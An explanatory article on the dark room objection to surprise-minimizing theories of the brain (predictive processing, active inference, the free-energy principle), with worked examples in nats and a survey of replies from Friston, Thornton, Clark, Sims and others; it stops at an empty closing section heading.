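# The dark room problem for agents that minimize surprise

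## What does it mean for an agent to minimize surprise?

The dark room problem is an objection to a family of theories in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. These theories hold that a brain, and perhaps any agent, acts to keep its sensory input as unsurprising as possible, and that a goal is an observation the agent expects to make. In a dark, silent, empty room, sensory input hardly changes and is easy to predict. According to the objection, an agent that minimizes surprise should therefore look for such a room and stay there, but people and other animals do not. Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on what "surprise" means, because the theories use the word in a technical sense.

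### Surprisal

In the technical sense, the surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$, the negative natural logarithm of the probability $p(o)$ that a model gives it. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, prefer the term "surprisal", which distinguishes the number from the feeling. An observation of probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 nats, one of probability 0.5 has 0.69 nats, and one of probability 0.01 has 4.61 nats. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats, so surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

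An observation has high surprisal when it is unusual under the model. As Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, this does not mean that the agent consciously experiences surprise. A human body is normally near 37 °C, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* classes a reading of 29 °C or 41 °C as very surprising. A patient who has been at 41 °C for hours will not be astonished by the next reading, but that reading is still rare for a human body.

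Surprisal is also relative to a model. Being surrounded by water is unsurprising for a fish but surprising for most land animals, and how surprising darkness is likewise depends on the agent's model. The theories concern the long run more than the moment, so an agent can accept a startling minute if it leads to a more predictable year. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) describes agents that keep surprisal low over time. Karl Friston is the neuroscientist behind the free-energy principle, the most general of these theories.

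### The generative model and the free-energy bound

An agent has access to its observations but not to their causes. The theories therefore assume it has a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden states of the world (including the agent's own body) produce observations. The model consists of a prior $p(s)$, the probability of each hidden state before any observation, and a likelihood $p(o \mid s)$, the probability of each observation given each state. Their product is the joint probability $p(o,s)$, and summing this over all hidden states gives $p(o)$, which determines the observation's surprisal.

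Suppose a small creature has a skin sensor that reads only "warm" or "cold". The hidden state is whether its body is at its normal 37 degrees or chilled. Its model gives the normal state a probability of 0.9 and the chilled state 0.1. A cold reading has probability 0.2 in the normal state, since a draught will produce one, and 0.9 in the chilled state. The overall probability of a cold reading is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, and its surprisal is 1.31 nats.

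With two hidden states the sum takes one line. With many interacting causes the number of terms can grow exponentially, and no brain could plausibly work through them. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers deal with the same difficulty by computing a different quantity, variational free energy. The agent holds a provisional belief $q(s)$ about the hidden states and evaluates

$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)} = D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big] - \ln p(o).$$

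The middle expression contains only what the agent already has, its belief and its model. The expression on the right shows why free energy is useful. Its last term, $-\ln p(o)$, is the surprisal. The term before it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's belief is from $p(s \mid o)$, the belief that exact Bayesian reasoning would reach from the observation. A divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal ($F \geq -\ln p(o)$), and the two are equal only when the agent's belief equals $p(s \mid o)$. The name comes from a formal resemblance to free energy in thermodynamics, but no heat is involved, and *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) stresses that the quantity has no biological content of its own.

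Suppose the creature now gets a cold reading. If it keeps its prior belief (0.9 normal, 0.1 chilled), its free energy is 1.46 nats. If it instead updates by Bayes' rule to two thirds normal and one third chilled, its free energy falls to 1.31 nats, which is the surprisal of the reading and the lowest value it can reach by changing its belief.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, and Da Costa and colleagues also write the same quantity as complexity minus accuracy:

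$$F = D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln p(o \mid s)\big].$$

Complexity is the distance between the agent's current belief and its prior. Accuracy is the average log probability of the observation under the states the agent now believes in. Minimizing free energy therefore favours an explanation that fits the data with little change to the prior. "Belief" is also a technical term here for a probability distribution, which the agent need not be able to put into words.

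### Changing the belief or changing the input

These theories call the revision of $q(s)$ perception. Once perception has made the creature's belief correct, only a different observation can bring free energy below 1.31 nats. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's actions can change surprisal itself, because they affect which observations it samples. If the creature moves into the sun and the sensor turns to "warm", an observation of probability 0.73, surprisal falls to 0.31 nats.

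So there are two ways to remove a mismatch between expectation and input, and something has to settle which of the two gives way. In these models it is precision, the inverse of the variance, which serves as a measure of confidence. Give the creature a proper thermometer in place of its two-valued sensor. It expects its body to be at 37 degrees, and the thermometer reads $o$. If both the expectation and the sensory noise follow bell curves, and the creature's estimate of its temperature is $\mu$, free energy comes down (leaving out terms that do not depend on $\mu$ or $o$) to two weighted squared errors:

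$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{o}(o-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{p}(\mu-37)^2,$$

where $\lambda_{o}$ is the precision of the thermometer and $\lambda_{p}$ that of the expectation. The best estimate is the average of the reading and the expectation, with the precisions as weights. Let the reading be 35. With equal precisions the creature settles on 36. If the thermometer is nine times as precise as the expectation, the estimate is 35.2, and the creature in effect accepts that it is cold. If the expectation is nine times as precise, the estimate stays at 36.8. The reading then disagrees with the estimate by 1.8 degrees, and movement towards warmth is the way to close that gap.

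Buckley and colleagues simulate such an agent on a frictionless plane where the temperature varies with position. It starts where the temperature is 20, and its model contains a desired temperature of 4. They first keep it from moving. When its confidence in its senses exceeds its confidence in its model by several orders of magnitude, it infers the local temperature correctly and its desired temperature has almost no influence. When the two confidence levels are equal, its estimate settles between the sensed and desired temperatures. They then let the agent with equal confidence levels move, and it travels to where the temperature is 4. Its free energy, which inference had already reduced, falls further.

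The agent's model is false. It describes a world whose forces carry the agent towards a temperature of 4, but the simulated world contains no such forces. The agent's own movement makes the prediction come true.

### Three theories of different scope

Writers on this topic do not always distinguish between predictive processing, free energy minimization, and active inference. Predictive processing is a family of theories that say the brain's central task is to minimize errors in predicting sensory input. In these theories, predictions travel down through a hierarchy of brain areas, and errors travel up and correct them. According to *From Representation to Enactment* (2025), schemes of this type minimize free energy by reducing prediction errors weighted by their precision. Active inference extends the idea to action, so that the agent also changes its input to fit its predictions.

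The free-energy principle is broader than either, since it covers any system that persists. According to *Active inference goes to school*, a self-organizing system that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings must, by definition, mostly occupy a limited set of states that are probable for its kind. On this view, active inference is an account of how agents do this. Da Costa and colleagues, however, use "active inference" both for a principle about living systems and for a hypothesis about the brain processes that might implement it.

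One can accept the narrower claims without the wider ones. For example, someone may hold that the visual system minimizes prediction error but deny that everything an animal wants is a prediction. The dark room objection applies only if minimizing surprise is supposed to explain action as well as perception, because a theory of perception alone doesn't predict where an animal will go.

### Goals as expected observations

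People ordinarily distinguish expectations from goals, since someone can expect rain and want sunshine. Active inference proposes to treat goals as a kind of expectation. A creature has 37 °C as a goal because it confidently expects to observe that temperature and moves when its thermometer shows a different one. *Consciousness in active inference* likewise describes the physiological variables that an organism must keep within bounds as prior expectations of high precision. For Da Costa and colleagues, some of these expectations are innate, including a body temperature around 37 °C, and experience cannot revise them. Such an expectation can still tolerate small departures, but living in the cold will not teach the agent to expect a lower temperature.

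To show that behaviour can arise without any notion of reward, Friston and colleagues (2009) gave a simulated agent the expectation that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never exactly repeats. Nothing in the environment supported such movement, and without action or outside forces the agent's state would have decayed to zero. But they set the precision of the expected motion very high, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. The agent moved itself along the path and kept to it even when they pushed it off course. When they switched off its ability to act, it wandered around a fixed point.

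"Expect" can mean two things here. Suppose a creature is sitting in a cold field at dusk. It has a forecast, $q(o)$, of what it will observe if it follows a given course of action, and it may forecast a reading of 35 degrees with probability 0.9 if it stays put. It also has a distribution over the observations it is set up to obtain, called the preferred distribution $p^*(o)$ in the notation of *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which might give 35 degrees a probability of only 0.05. If the reading is 35, its surprise is 0.11 nats under the forecast, because the creature predicted it, but 3.00 nats under the preferred distribution, because it is the wrong temperature for the creature.

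In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) distinguish an agent's forecast, which describes how things are, from its preferred distribution, which describes how they should be. The forecast depends on the actions the agent is considering and on what it has learned about its world. The preferred distribution is the same whatever the agent plans to do, and in general somebody has to specify it in advance, because most agents of this kind cannot learn what they should aim for. Its exact form affected learning when Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. Ten agents with a preferred square for each step all reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with a single fixed preference for the final square took longer to learn and kept making mistakes, though they learned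 more about the grid.

Sajid and colleagues likewise distinguish predicted outcomes from preferred outcomes. Agents of this type plan by comparing the two. They favour courses of action whose predicted outcomes have low average surprise, measured against the preferred distribution (formally, a cross-entropy). Many of them use a fuller score, expected free energy, which also counts the information they expect to gain.

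Other versions have no such separation. In the 2009 model, and in the simulation by Buckley and colleagues, a single generative model represents both what the agent predicts and what it prefers, so the agent's prediction that it will be at its desired temperature is its desire. Da Costa and colleagues fall in between. Their planning equations compare two distributions, but they place the preferences inside the generative model, as an "optimism bias" that makes preferred sensations more probable under that model.

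Much of the dispute over dark rooms is about whether these are one distribution or two. If there is only one, the creature in the field cannot coherently give 35 degrees a probability of both 0.9 and 0.05 for the same moment, and it is hard to see how it could want something it does not expect. If there are two, it can do both, but then $p^*(o)$ seems to describe what the creature wants more than what it expects.

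## What is the dark room objection, and who raised it?

The dark room objection is that animals driven only to minimize surprise would settle in the dullest surroundings they could find. Animals don't do this, so minimizing surprise cannot be all that drives them. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, gives the argument this form and adds that a place without stimuli is also without food or mates, so a creature that moved in would die without offspring. The room need not be literal. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, use the term for the state an agent would occupy if it only minimized prediction error.

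Here is the argument in steps, with the replies that reject each premise:

1. An agent acts only to minimize its surprise. Theorists who give the brain other drives as well, such as reward learning, deny this.
2. The less an agent's input varies, the less it surprises the agent. Friston denies this, because surprise depends on what the agent's model leads it to expect.
3. In a dark, silent, empty room, input varies as little as it can anywhere. Those who point to hunger and thirst deny this, because signals from the body go on changing.
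4. Staying in the room costs the agent nothing in later surprise. Those who appeal to the value of information deny this, because an agent that explores can learn to predict better.
5. So an agent should find such a room and stay there.
6. People and other animals do not do this. Friston mentions animals adapted to caves as a partial exception, but nobody claims that people live this way.
7. So agents do not act only to minimize surprise.

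The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The appeal to information can be a weaker defence than it looks. If exploring matters because it makes later input less surprising, the agent is still minimizing surprise, only over a longer period. If the agent values information for its own sake, it has a second aim, and the defender has conceded the conclusion.

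A theorist can also openly concede that minimizing surprise does not explain all behaviour. Sims describes "mixed" theories in which some behaviour comes from model-free learning, where an animal learns by trial and error which options bring rewards, without a model of why they do. An animal that seeks rewards will leave a room that has none. Sims doubts that many predictive-processing theorists want to take this position, because it gives up the single mechanism for perception and action that made the theory attractive. He also questions whether the most developed mixed theory, proposed by the philosopher Andy Clark, is really mixed. Clark suggests that a higher-level model determines when the brain relies on model-free habits and when it plans. If that model also works by minimizing surprise, there is again only one drive, and the objection returns.

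### Before it had a name

The worry is older than the theories people now raise it against. Sims finds it in Sigmund Freud, who in 1895 adopted Gustav Fechner's idea that the mind works to keep a certain quantity low. Freud then had to add a "reality principle" to deal with very similar difficulties.

In 1992 the mathematician David Mumford proposed an early form of predictive processing, in which pairs of cortical areas exchange predictions and errors. In a footnote he described perfect prediction as the state the cortex strives for and likened it to Nirvana, where "new stimuli cause the merest ripple in your consciousness". Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the dark room problem to this footnote but notes that Mumford meant it as an observation, not an objection. Mumford had no reason to be troubled by the comparison, because his paper dealt with the sensory half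 of the cortex and left planning and action for a sequel. It therefore did not imply that an animal would seek out that state.

The dispute with Friston began with three other complaints, which Thornton (2010) made in *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle* about an article setting out Friston's theory. The first is that sensory data are ambiguous, and inspecting them cannot settle which of several possible causes produced them. The second is that the theory lacks a principle for deciding which causes a brain can represent at all, so an agent seems able to build an internal structure that matches its world only if it already has one. The third is that if free energy is merely a stand-in for surprise, it adds nothing to an explanation based on surprise.

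Friston replied in the pages that followed. Prior expectations resolve ambiguity, he wrote, and researchers in biophysics routinely use the same mathematics on problems that the data leave open. The form of the generative model determines which causes a brain can represent. Learning prunes that form, and one could regard natural selection as improving it over many generations. He also wrote that an agent can compute free energy but not surprise. This last answer is a good one, because computing surprise requires a sum with too many terms. The answer about natural selection leaves much of the explanation for later, and the same question came up again two years later, this time with the example of a dark room.

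### Thornton's dilemma

The name became standard with Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. They call the objection a recurrent puzzle that critics raise, and do not credit it to any one person. The paper is a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark), modelled on the prologue to Arthur Eddington's *Space, Time, and Gravitation*. In it, Thornton gives the best-known statement of the objection, whose main target is Friston, the paper's first author.

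Thornton asks the reader to imagine turning up for a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch. The running makes sense if the spectator decides that this is an athletics meeting, but it was surprising only because the spectator had interpreted the event as a football match. The amount of surprise to remove depends on the spectator's initial interpretation, so surprise reduction cannot by itself explain where interpretations come from. Thornton concludes that the account is either circular or incomplete.

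One way to answer the objection is to let theorists attribute any model to an agent. A theorist can then always credit an animal with a model under which the dark room is surprising. But the theorist can explain any other behaviour the same way, so the hypothesis seems true by definition.

Alternatively, the agent works from raw sensory data without interpreting it, and the probability of a reading is how often it occurs. Suppose a light sensor has four possible readings. In a garden each occurs a quarter of the time, so the average surprise is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. In a dark room the sensor always gives the same reading, so that reading has a probability of 1 and the average surprise is 0, the lowest possible value. This version of the hypothesis is definite about behaviour but absurd, because it implies that every agent should block out its senses or go to the nearest dark room and never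 move again.

Friston rejects the idea that surprise is a property of raw data, because in his theory it exists only relative to a model. He objects much less to the charge that his principle is true by definition. In the dialogue, he says that dark-room agents can exist only if some creatures can survive indefinitely in dark rooms. He calls this tautology deliberate and compares it to natural selection, where an animal is here because it is fit and is fit because it is here. He sees the principle as a description of living systems, not a method for making them.

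He also denies that the explanation is circular. The spectator can switch from football to athletics because he already has models of both. He learned those models, and evolution had equipped him to live long enough to learn them. Free energy falls at each of these timescales. This does make the regress less mysterious. Thornton's next example raises the question of whether minimizing surprise or something else settles the matter at the longest timescale.

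### Four robots at a football match

Thornton imagines a set of "cambots", autonomous robots that are supposed to film football from good angles. All of them minimize surprise, but each assigns probabilities to the pixels in its image differently. In his example, a blob of pink appears in the top right corner of the image.

| Robot | What its pixel probabilities depend on | Surprise at the blob | What it does |
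|---|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | How light falls on three-dimensional objects | Intermediate, because pink is possible but unlikely in a stadium | Moves around to sharpen the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier |
| MIN2 | The statistics of the image itself, under which an image made only of blobs is the least surprising | Very low | Nothing |
| MIN3 | The texture formed by neighbouring pixels | High, because an untextured patch is improbable | Wanders until it finds a tartan flag in a back room |
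| MIN4 | Real events as people understand them, including the rules of football | Extremely high, because the blob is a pink elephant on the pitch | Flees in search of somewhere more predictable |

None of the robots films the match. MIN3 ends up in something close to a dark room with a pattern on the wall, and MIN2 in effect finds its dark room without moving. Thornton argues that one could keep inventing such robots indefinitely. Until somebody specifies how an agent gets its probabilities, almost any behaviour can be described as reducing surprise.

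Clark thinks the choice is less free than Thornton suggests. If only robots that act in certain ways survive and reproduce, such as those that avoid crashing into barriers, then the robots' ways of measuring surprise will come to suit the conditions they live in.

Friston bases his answer on model evidence, the probability that a model assigns to the data, so low surprise is the same as high evidence. He says there may be infinitely many possible cambots, each minimizing its own free energy, but only one has the lowest average free energy, and evolution or a robot designer would select that one.

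This is hard to accept as it stands, because in the robot example MIN2 has very low surprise and MIN4 has extremely high surprise, so selecting for the lowest score appears to favour the robot that does nothing. Statisticians compare models on the same data, but these robots collect their own data and describe it in different terms (textures for one, elephants and offside rules for another). The owner would soon scrap a camera that never turned towards the ball, but only because the owner wants good film, and surprise does not explain that wish. Clark's appeal to selection avoids this difficulty because he allows selection to favour whatever suits the conditions.

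Clark himself raises a related doubt. Calling one robot the best requires specifying its task and the period over which to average, and he doesn't see that the free-energy account specifies either. Friston replies that the task is only to minimize free energy over time, and that an agent that minimizes it at every moment also minimizes the average. That doesn't follow if "at every moment" means always taking the least surprising next step, because each step affects which steps are available later.

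He also claims that the principle picks out one optimal inhabitant for any given environment. Clark objects that many species share a woodland, each adapted to it in its own way, and he isn't sure what "optimal" could mean there. Friston replies that one could in principle rank the woodland's animals by the entropy of their sensory states, which is their average surprise over time. Animals that kept surprise low only briefly would have a higher average and lower fitness. Clark also asks whether the hypothesis that creatures live longer by reducing surprise is just a tautology, and Friston answers "Yes and no". It is a truism that agents which frequent unsurprising states are often in those states, but Friston holds that the free-energy principle also explains how they manage this and why adaptive agents must perceive. Klein agrees that they must perceive but finds the claim hardly controversial.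 He remarks that Leibniz was probably the last major philosopher to deny that adaptive action requires causal contact with the world.

The dialogue ends with less agreement among the three than its friendly tone suggests. Clark grants that the dark room does not attract creatures like us, but says we then have to explain how we became such creatures. He doubts that every important feature of the human mind reflects free-energy minimization, since many may be the result of accidents of evolutionary and cultural history. Thornton agrees that the free-energy principle depends on such contingent influences but complains that it cannot explain them. He expects computer simulations to settle the matter in time.

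### Three problems under one name

People who argue about dark rooms are often arguing about different problems. Sims separates three, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The negative problem, as he calls it, is about which surroundings an agent should seek. Any stimulus changes the organism's state and is in that sense at least slightly surprising, so an agent that minimizes surprise should minimize stimulation. The usual reply is to define surprise relative to a model, so that the least surprising surroundings are the ones the agent expects.

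Even if that reply works, there is still the positive problem of explaining why animals explore, play and exploit a piece of luck. What is probable for an animal can differ from what is good for it. Sims quotes three cases from Gershman and Daw. The first amphibian to leave the water should not dive back in merely because it is used to water, a wolf that finds a sudden glut of deer should not limit itself to its usual portion, and a woman who has been poor all her life should not refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be a rare state for her. None of these cases involves a dark room, so showing that dark rooms are surprising doesn't help explain them.

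A defender can reply that the wolf's expectation of eating well whenever it can came from evolution, not from its own meagre meals. This reply raises what Sims calls the triviality problem, which is whether the theory has any empirical content. If evolution can supply whatever expectation the behaviour requires, it is unclear what behaviour the theory rules out. This is also one side of Thornton's dilemma. Friston's reply about models did not satisfy Thornton because it addressed which surroundings an agent seeks, while he was asking what limits the choice of model.

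How much each problem matters depends on how much the theory is supposed to explain. A theory of perception alone faces none of them. Someone who applies surprise minimization to everything the brain does, but to nothing outside it, has to explain where the brain's expectations come from without treating evolution as another case of surprise minimization. Friston can treat evolution that way, which gives him plenty to say about the surroundings an animal expects but also leaves him more exposed than anyone else to the charge that his theory is trivial.

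### The objection since 2012

After the 2012 exchange, the psychologists Sun and Firestone argued in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that the objection is more serious than it first appears. The most natural reply is that anyone in such a room would get hungry and leave. They agree that people would leave, but argue that the theory has to show that minimizing prediction error would make them leave. Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. As Klein puts it in a passage they quote, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." Changing signals from the body therefore do not answer the objection unless the agent also expects to be fed.

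Sun and Firestone take curiosity more seriously, since exploring now might reduce prediction error later. But people also dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and read poetry, and it is not clear that all of this improves anyone's predictions. They accept that one reply solves the negative problem of getting the agent out of the room, namely that agents predict they will not linger in dark places. But they object that this reply is trivial, because it would also explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stay still. They liken it to the behaviorists' use of "self-reinforcement" to explain whatever people do.

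The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restated the objection in its simple form in his 2024 book *Living on Earth*. Lundh (2026) quotes the passage in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a textbook that Friston co-wrote. Godfrey-Smith says that anyone who really wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room and come out as little as possible, and that this is a biological dead end. He concludes that perception and action are not *just* for reducing surprise, which leaves room for surprise reduction as one aim among several.

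Lundh thinks the objection fails because surprise is always relative to a particular model, and human models do not favour the dark. But he explains this by saying that these models contain preferences as well as predictions, including a preference for light over darkness. Godfrey-Smith could accept that too. If this preference is what gets people out of the room, defenders of surprise minimization still have to show that it is a kind of expectation.

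## Why would a dark room surprise a creature like us?

The most common reply to the dark room objection is to reject its second premise, that less varied input surprises an agent less. A creature built for a lit, varied world gives prolonged darkness a low probability, so even unvarying darkness surprises it. In the dialogue by Thornton and colleagues, Friston compares the dark room to a football ground that a spectator finds empty when he arrives for a match. Hardly anything changes in front of him, but he is surprised until he finds an explanation, such as having come a day early. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, go further and say that the supposed problem was always just a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

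### Variation and surprise

In Friston's notation, $H(s)$ is the entropy of an agent's sensations, which depends only on how much they vary. $H(s \mid m)$ is their average surprise, which also depends on the model $m$ that predicts them. (His $s$ stands for sensations, written $o$ in the equations above, not for hidden states.) A dark room minimizes $H(s)$, but Friston replies that agents minimize $H(s \mid m)$.

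The notation can mislead. In information theory $H(s \mid m)$ usually means the uncertainty about $s$ that remains once $m$ is known. If the sensations never vary, no uncertainty remains with or without $m$, so on this reading both quantities would be zero in a dark room and the reply would fail. Friston's verbal description fits the cross-entropy introduced earlier, which scores the agent's forecast $q(o)$ by its preferred distribution $p^*(o)$. Assuming that the forecast is accurate, one can split this quantity into two parts:

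$$-\sum_o q(o)\ln p^*(o) \;=\; H[q(o)] + D_{KL}\big[q(o)\,\|\,p^*(o)\big].$$

The left side is the average surprise. The right side comes from writing $-\ln p^*(o)$ as $-\ln q(o) + \ln\frac{q(o)}{p^*(o)}$ and averaging both parts over $q(o)$. The first term measures how much the agent's input varies, and the second measures how far that input is from what the agent is set up to obtain. The dark room objection is based only on the first term.

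Suppose a creature's preferred distribution gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of four lit scenes 0.2475. Its options, in nats, are:

| What the creature does | Entropy | Divergence | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the dark room | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Moves evenly among the four lit scenes | 1.39 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| Stays at one lit scene | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The dark room has zero entropy, but its average surprise is more than three times that of moving among the lit scenes. So the second premise is false for this creature, and it will leave the room.

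The last row is less favorable to defenders. Each lit scene has a surprisal of 1.40 nats, no matter how often the creature has just seen it. The creature therefore has a reason to leave the dark, but it gains nothing by moving from one lit scene to another afterwards.

The result also depends on how the probability is spread. Suppose another creature gives darkness a probability of 0.3 and each of ten lit scenes 0.07. It expects light most of the time, but darkness is still the most probable single observation, with a surprisal of 1.20 nats against 2.66 for any lit scene. This creature would go to the dark room and stay. A rich environment divides the probability among many scenes, which weakens Friston's claim that agents which predict rich, stimulating environments will find the dark room surprising. Real animals may be in this position. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment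 systems* lists eating, sheltering, sleeping and mating as a rabbit's typical situations, and a rabbit with a burrow does much of its sheltering in the dark.

The same paper begins to answer this by describing a dark room as somewhere that humans do not expect to be "for long periods", although a bat might. People often spend eight hours in the dark overnight, but very rarely a month. If the preferred distribution covers stretches of time as well as single moments, a long stay in a dark room can be surprising even though darkness is common.

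### A favourite state in place of the dark room

Suppose a lizard can bask, feed or wander, and its preferred distribution gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its average surprise is 0.51 nats if it always basks and 0.90 nats if it divides its time in the preferred proportions. A lizard that minimizes average surprise will therefore only bask, even though its preferred distribution gives feeding and wandering a combined probability of 0.4.

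This happens with any such preferences. Average surprise is a weighted average of the surprisals of the separate outcomes, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the outcome with the lowest surprisal. If the agent can choose its outcomes freely, it picks the most probable one and stays with it, so it ends up in a pleasant, monotonous room instead of a dark one.

An agent that minimized only the divergence would behave differently. The lizard's divergence is 0.51 nats if it always basks and zero if it matches its preferred distribution, so it would spend 60 per cent of its time basking, 30 per cent feeding and 10 per cent wandering. The creature with the four lit scenes would do much better by moving among them (0.01 nats) than by staying at one (1.40 nats). The divergence equals average surprise minus entropy, so more variety lowers it when average surprise stays the same.

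*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) calls the two aims "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. An evidence objective maximizes the average log probability of the agent's observations under the desired distribution, or equivalently minimizes average surprise. According to *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021), an evidence objective pushes the agent toward observations with lower entropy, whereas a divergence objective leads it to match the desired distribution precisely.

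Schwartenbeck and colleagues use the divergence to explain why people seek variety. They score a course of action by the entropy of its outcomes plus the expected log probability of those outcomes under the agent's goals. When one outcome is clearly best, the second term dominates and the agent pursues that outcome. When several are about equally good, the entropy matters more and the agent tries to visit them all. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest this is why people like variety more in chocolate bars than in cars. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the target distribution is so sharp that it outweighs the entropy and the agent maximizes expected utility.

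When the lizard stops basking all day and starts matching its preferred distribution, its divergence from that distribution falls from 0.51 to zero, but its average surprise rises from 0.51 to 0.90. The variety in its behavior therefore comes from an aim that conflicts with minimizing average surprise. This counts against Schwartenbeck and colleagues' conclusion that minimizing surprise makes exploration mandatory, though matching a preferred distribution may still be a sensible way to build an agent.

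Matching also has odd consequences. The creature in the first example would now seek darkness one per cent of the time. Hunger is part of any animal's life, so an animal's preferred distribution might give it a probability of 0.1. The animal would then make itself go hungry a tenth of the time, even with food in front of it. People do sometimes pick their second-favourite chocolate bar for a change, but they don't go hungry for the same reason. A defender of matching can set the probability of hunger close to zero, but then the distribution no longer describes the life such animals lead.

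Friston's remarks in the dialogue suggest another remedy, which is to make variety part of what the agent expects. He argues that because the world keeps changing, selection has produced agents whose models "embody itinerant wandering through sensory states". Suppose the lizard's preferred distribution covers whole days, and the most probable day runs from basking to feeding to wandering and back to basking. The lizard then keeps its average surprise lowest by moving from one activity to the next, much as the simulated agent described earlier kept to its looping path. It would still repeat its most probable day for ever if it could, but that is much closer to how animals live than staying in one room. This remedy explains the lizard's behaviour entirely by its expectations, so the account needs an independent explanation of where those expectations come from.

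### Where the expectations come from

Friston's main answer is evolution, which changes the form and architecture of animals over many generations. A dark room is therefore unsurprising if and only if evolution or development has fitted the agent to predict and live in it. His example is troglophiles, animals that have evolved to model and navigate caves.

Cave animals are only weak evidence that any animal lives as the objection describes. Clark imagines a species for which staying in the dark is the best policy, but adds that the place must be rich in nutrients. An animal adapted to a cave with food would presumably find a bare room surprising too.

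*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats the evolutionary answer as an unconfirmed hypothesis, although it is easy to believe that animals which lingered in dark, empty places left fewer descendants. Even if they did, that does not establish the mechanism, because selection would equally favour animals that left because they expected light, because food was rewarding or because the dark frightened them. Friston's argument requires the first explanation, or something like it.

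Schwartenbeck and colleagues mention innate aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration, which would make a dark room surprising even to an animal with no expectations about light. Such an animal can predict its hunger and still find it surprising, just as the creature in the cold field predicted a reading of 35 degrees that was improbable under its preferred distribution. Da Costa and colleagues borrow a term from physics and describe an agent's preferences as a steady-state distribution, the pattern of states the agent returns to after a disturbance.

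*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* starts from the limited set of states that living animals usually occupy and treats them as the states an animal should aim for, so that staying among them is enough to be adaptive. This works well for body temperature, because the usual value is also the healthy one. It is less clear that it works for light and company, because how much of each an animal usually gets depends partly on where it lives.

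Learning is a third source. Sajid and colleagues note that active-inference agents can learn their own preferences over outcomes, which helps to explain why two people want different things. But learned preferences can also bring back the dark room problem. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers an agent whose preferred distribution follows the predictions of its own world model, so that it favours whatever changes it is already sure of. Under the usual rule for choosing actions, this agent would stay in the region where it predicts the least surprise. Similarly, an animal whose preferences closely tracked its experience would prefer the dark after spending long enough in it. So at least some of the expectations have to survive a long run of contrary experience, and defenders must explain why the agent does not revise them.

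### Optimistic predictions

*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020), a reply to the charge that this answer is trivial, calls such expectations optimistic predictions. The agent confidently expects a favourable state before the evidence supports it, then acts to make the expectation true. The paper's basic example is blood glucose. An animal may keep expecting an adequate level throughout a famine, and because this expectation does not fall with the food supply, the animal keeps foraging. In a dark room, the gap between the full stomach it predicts and the empty one it has widens until it goes out to eat. Planning works in a similar way. The agent assumes that it will reach the desired outcome and works out which behaviour would most reliably produce it.

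An agent that minimizes surprise has to be optimistic, in the sense that it gives its preferred states more probability than a neutral observer would. Left alone, a warm body cools and a fed one starves, so an accurate forecast would not help it. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (Fisher and Hohwy, 2024) quotes the textbook Friston co-wrote, which argues that an agent whose model merely copied what goes on outside would follow those processes to its own dissolution. Lundh finds this hard to accept for bacteria, because beliefs about what is likely seem to him too advanced for a single cell. Defenders can reply that a cell's chemistry could embody a "belief" in the technical sense. If so, "optimism" is a technical term as well, and evidence about hopeful people tells us little about cells.

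Van de Cruys and colleagues draw their evidence from people. Patients who expect a placebo to relieve their pain do get some relief, with effects as far down as the spinal cord, and the size of the effect changes when experimenters alter the patients' confidence. Patients who expect too much are soon disappointed and lose confidence in later relief. Depression seems to go with both greater realism and weaker motivation. Most people also rate themselves above average at complex tasks. (Van de Cruys and colleagues call this the Dunning–Kruger effect, though psychologists usually keep that name for a narrower finding, that the least skilled overrate themselves the most.)

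The placebo results are the most useful of these because they show that a confident expectation can change the state it predicts. But a patient can feel relief without getting out of bed, so the results do not show that an expectation can make someone leave a room. The link with depression is a correlation, so low motivation might make people more realistic, or a third factor might cause both.

Some of these expectations are learned, and some don't concern the body. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that people acquire some by forming habits and others from parents and peers. They suggest that in a hunger striker, a social or ideological expectation temporarily has greater precision than the expectation of being fed. Including such expectations makes the account much more flexible, which helps it describe people but makes it harder to defend against the charge that it is trivial.

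### A dissent from within the theory

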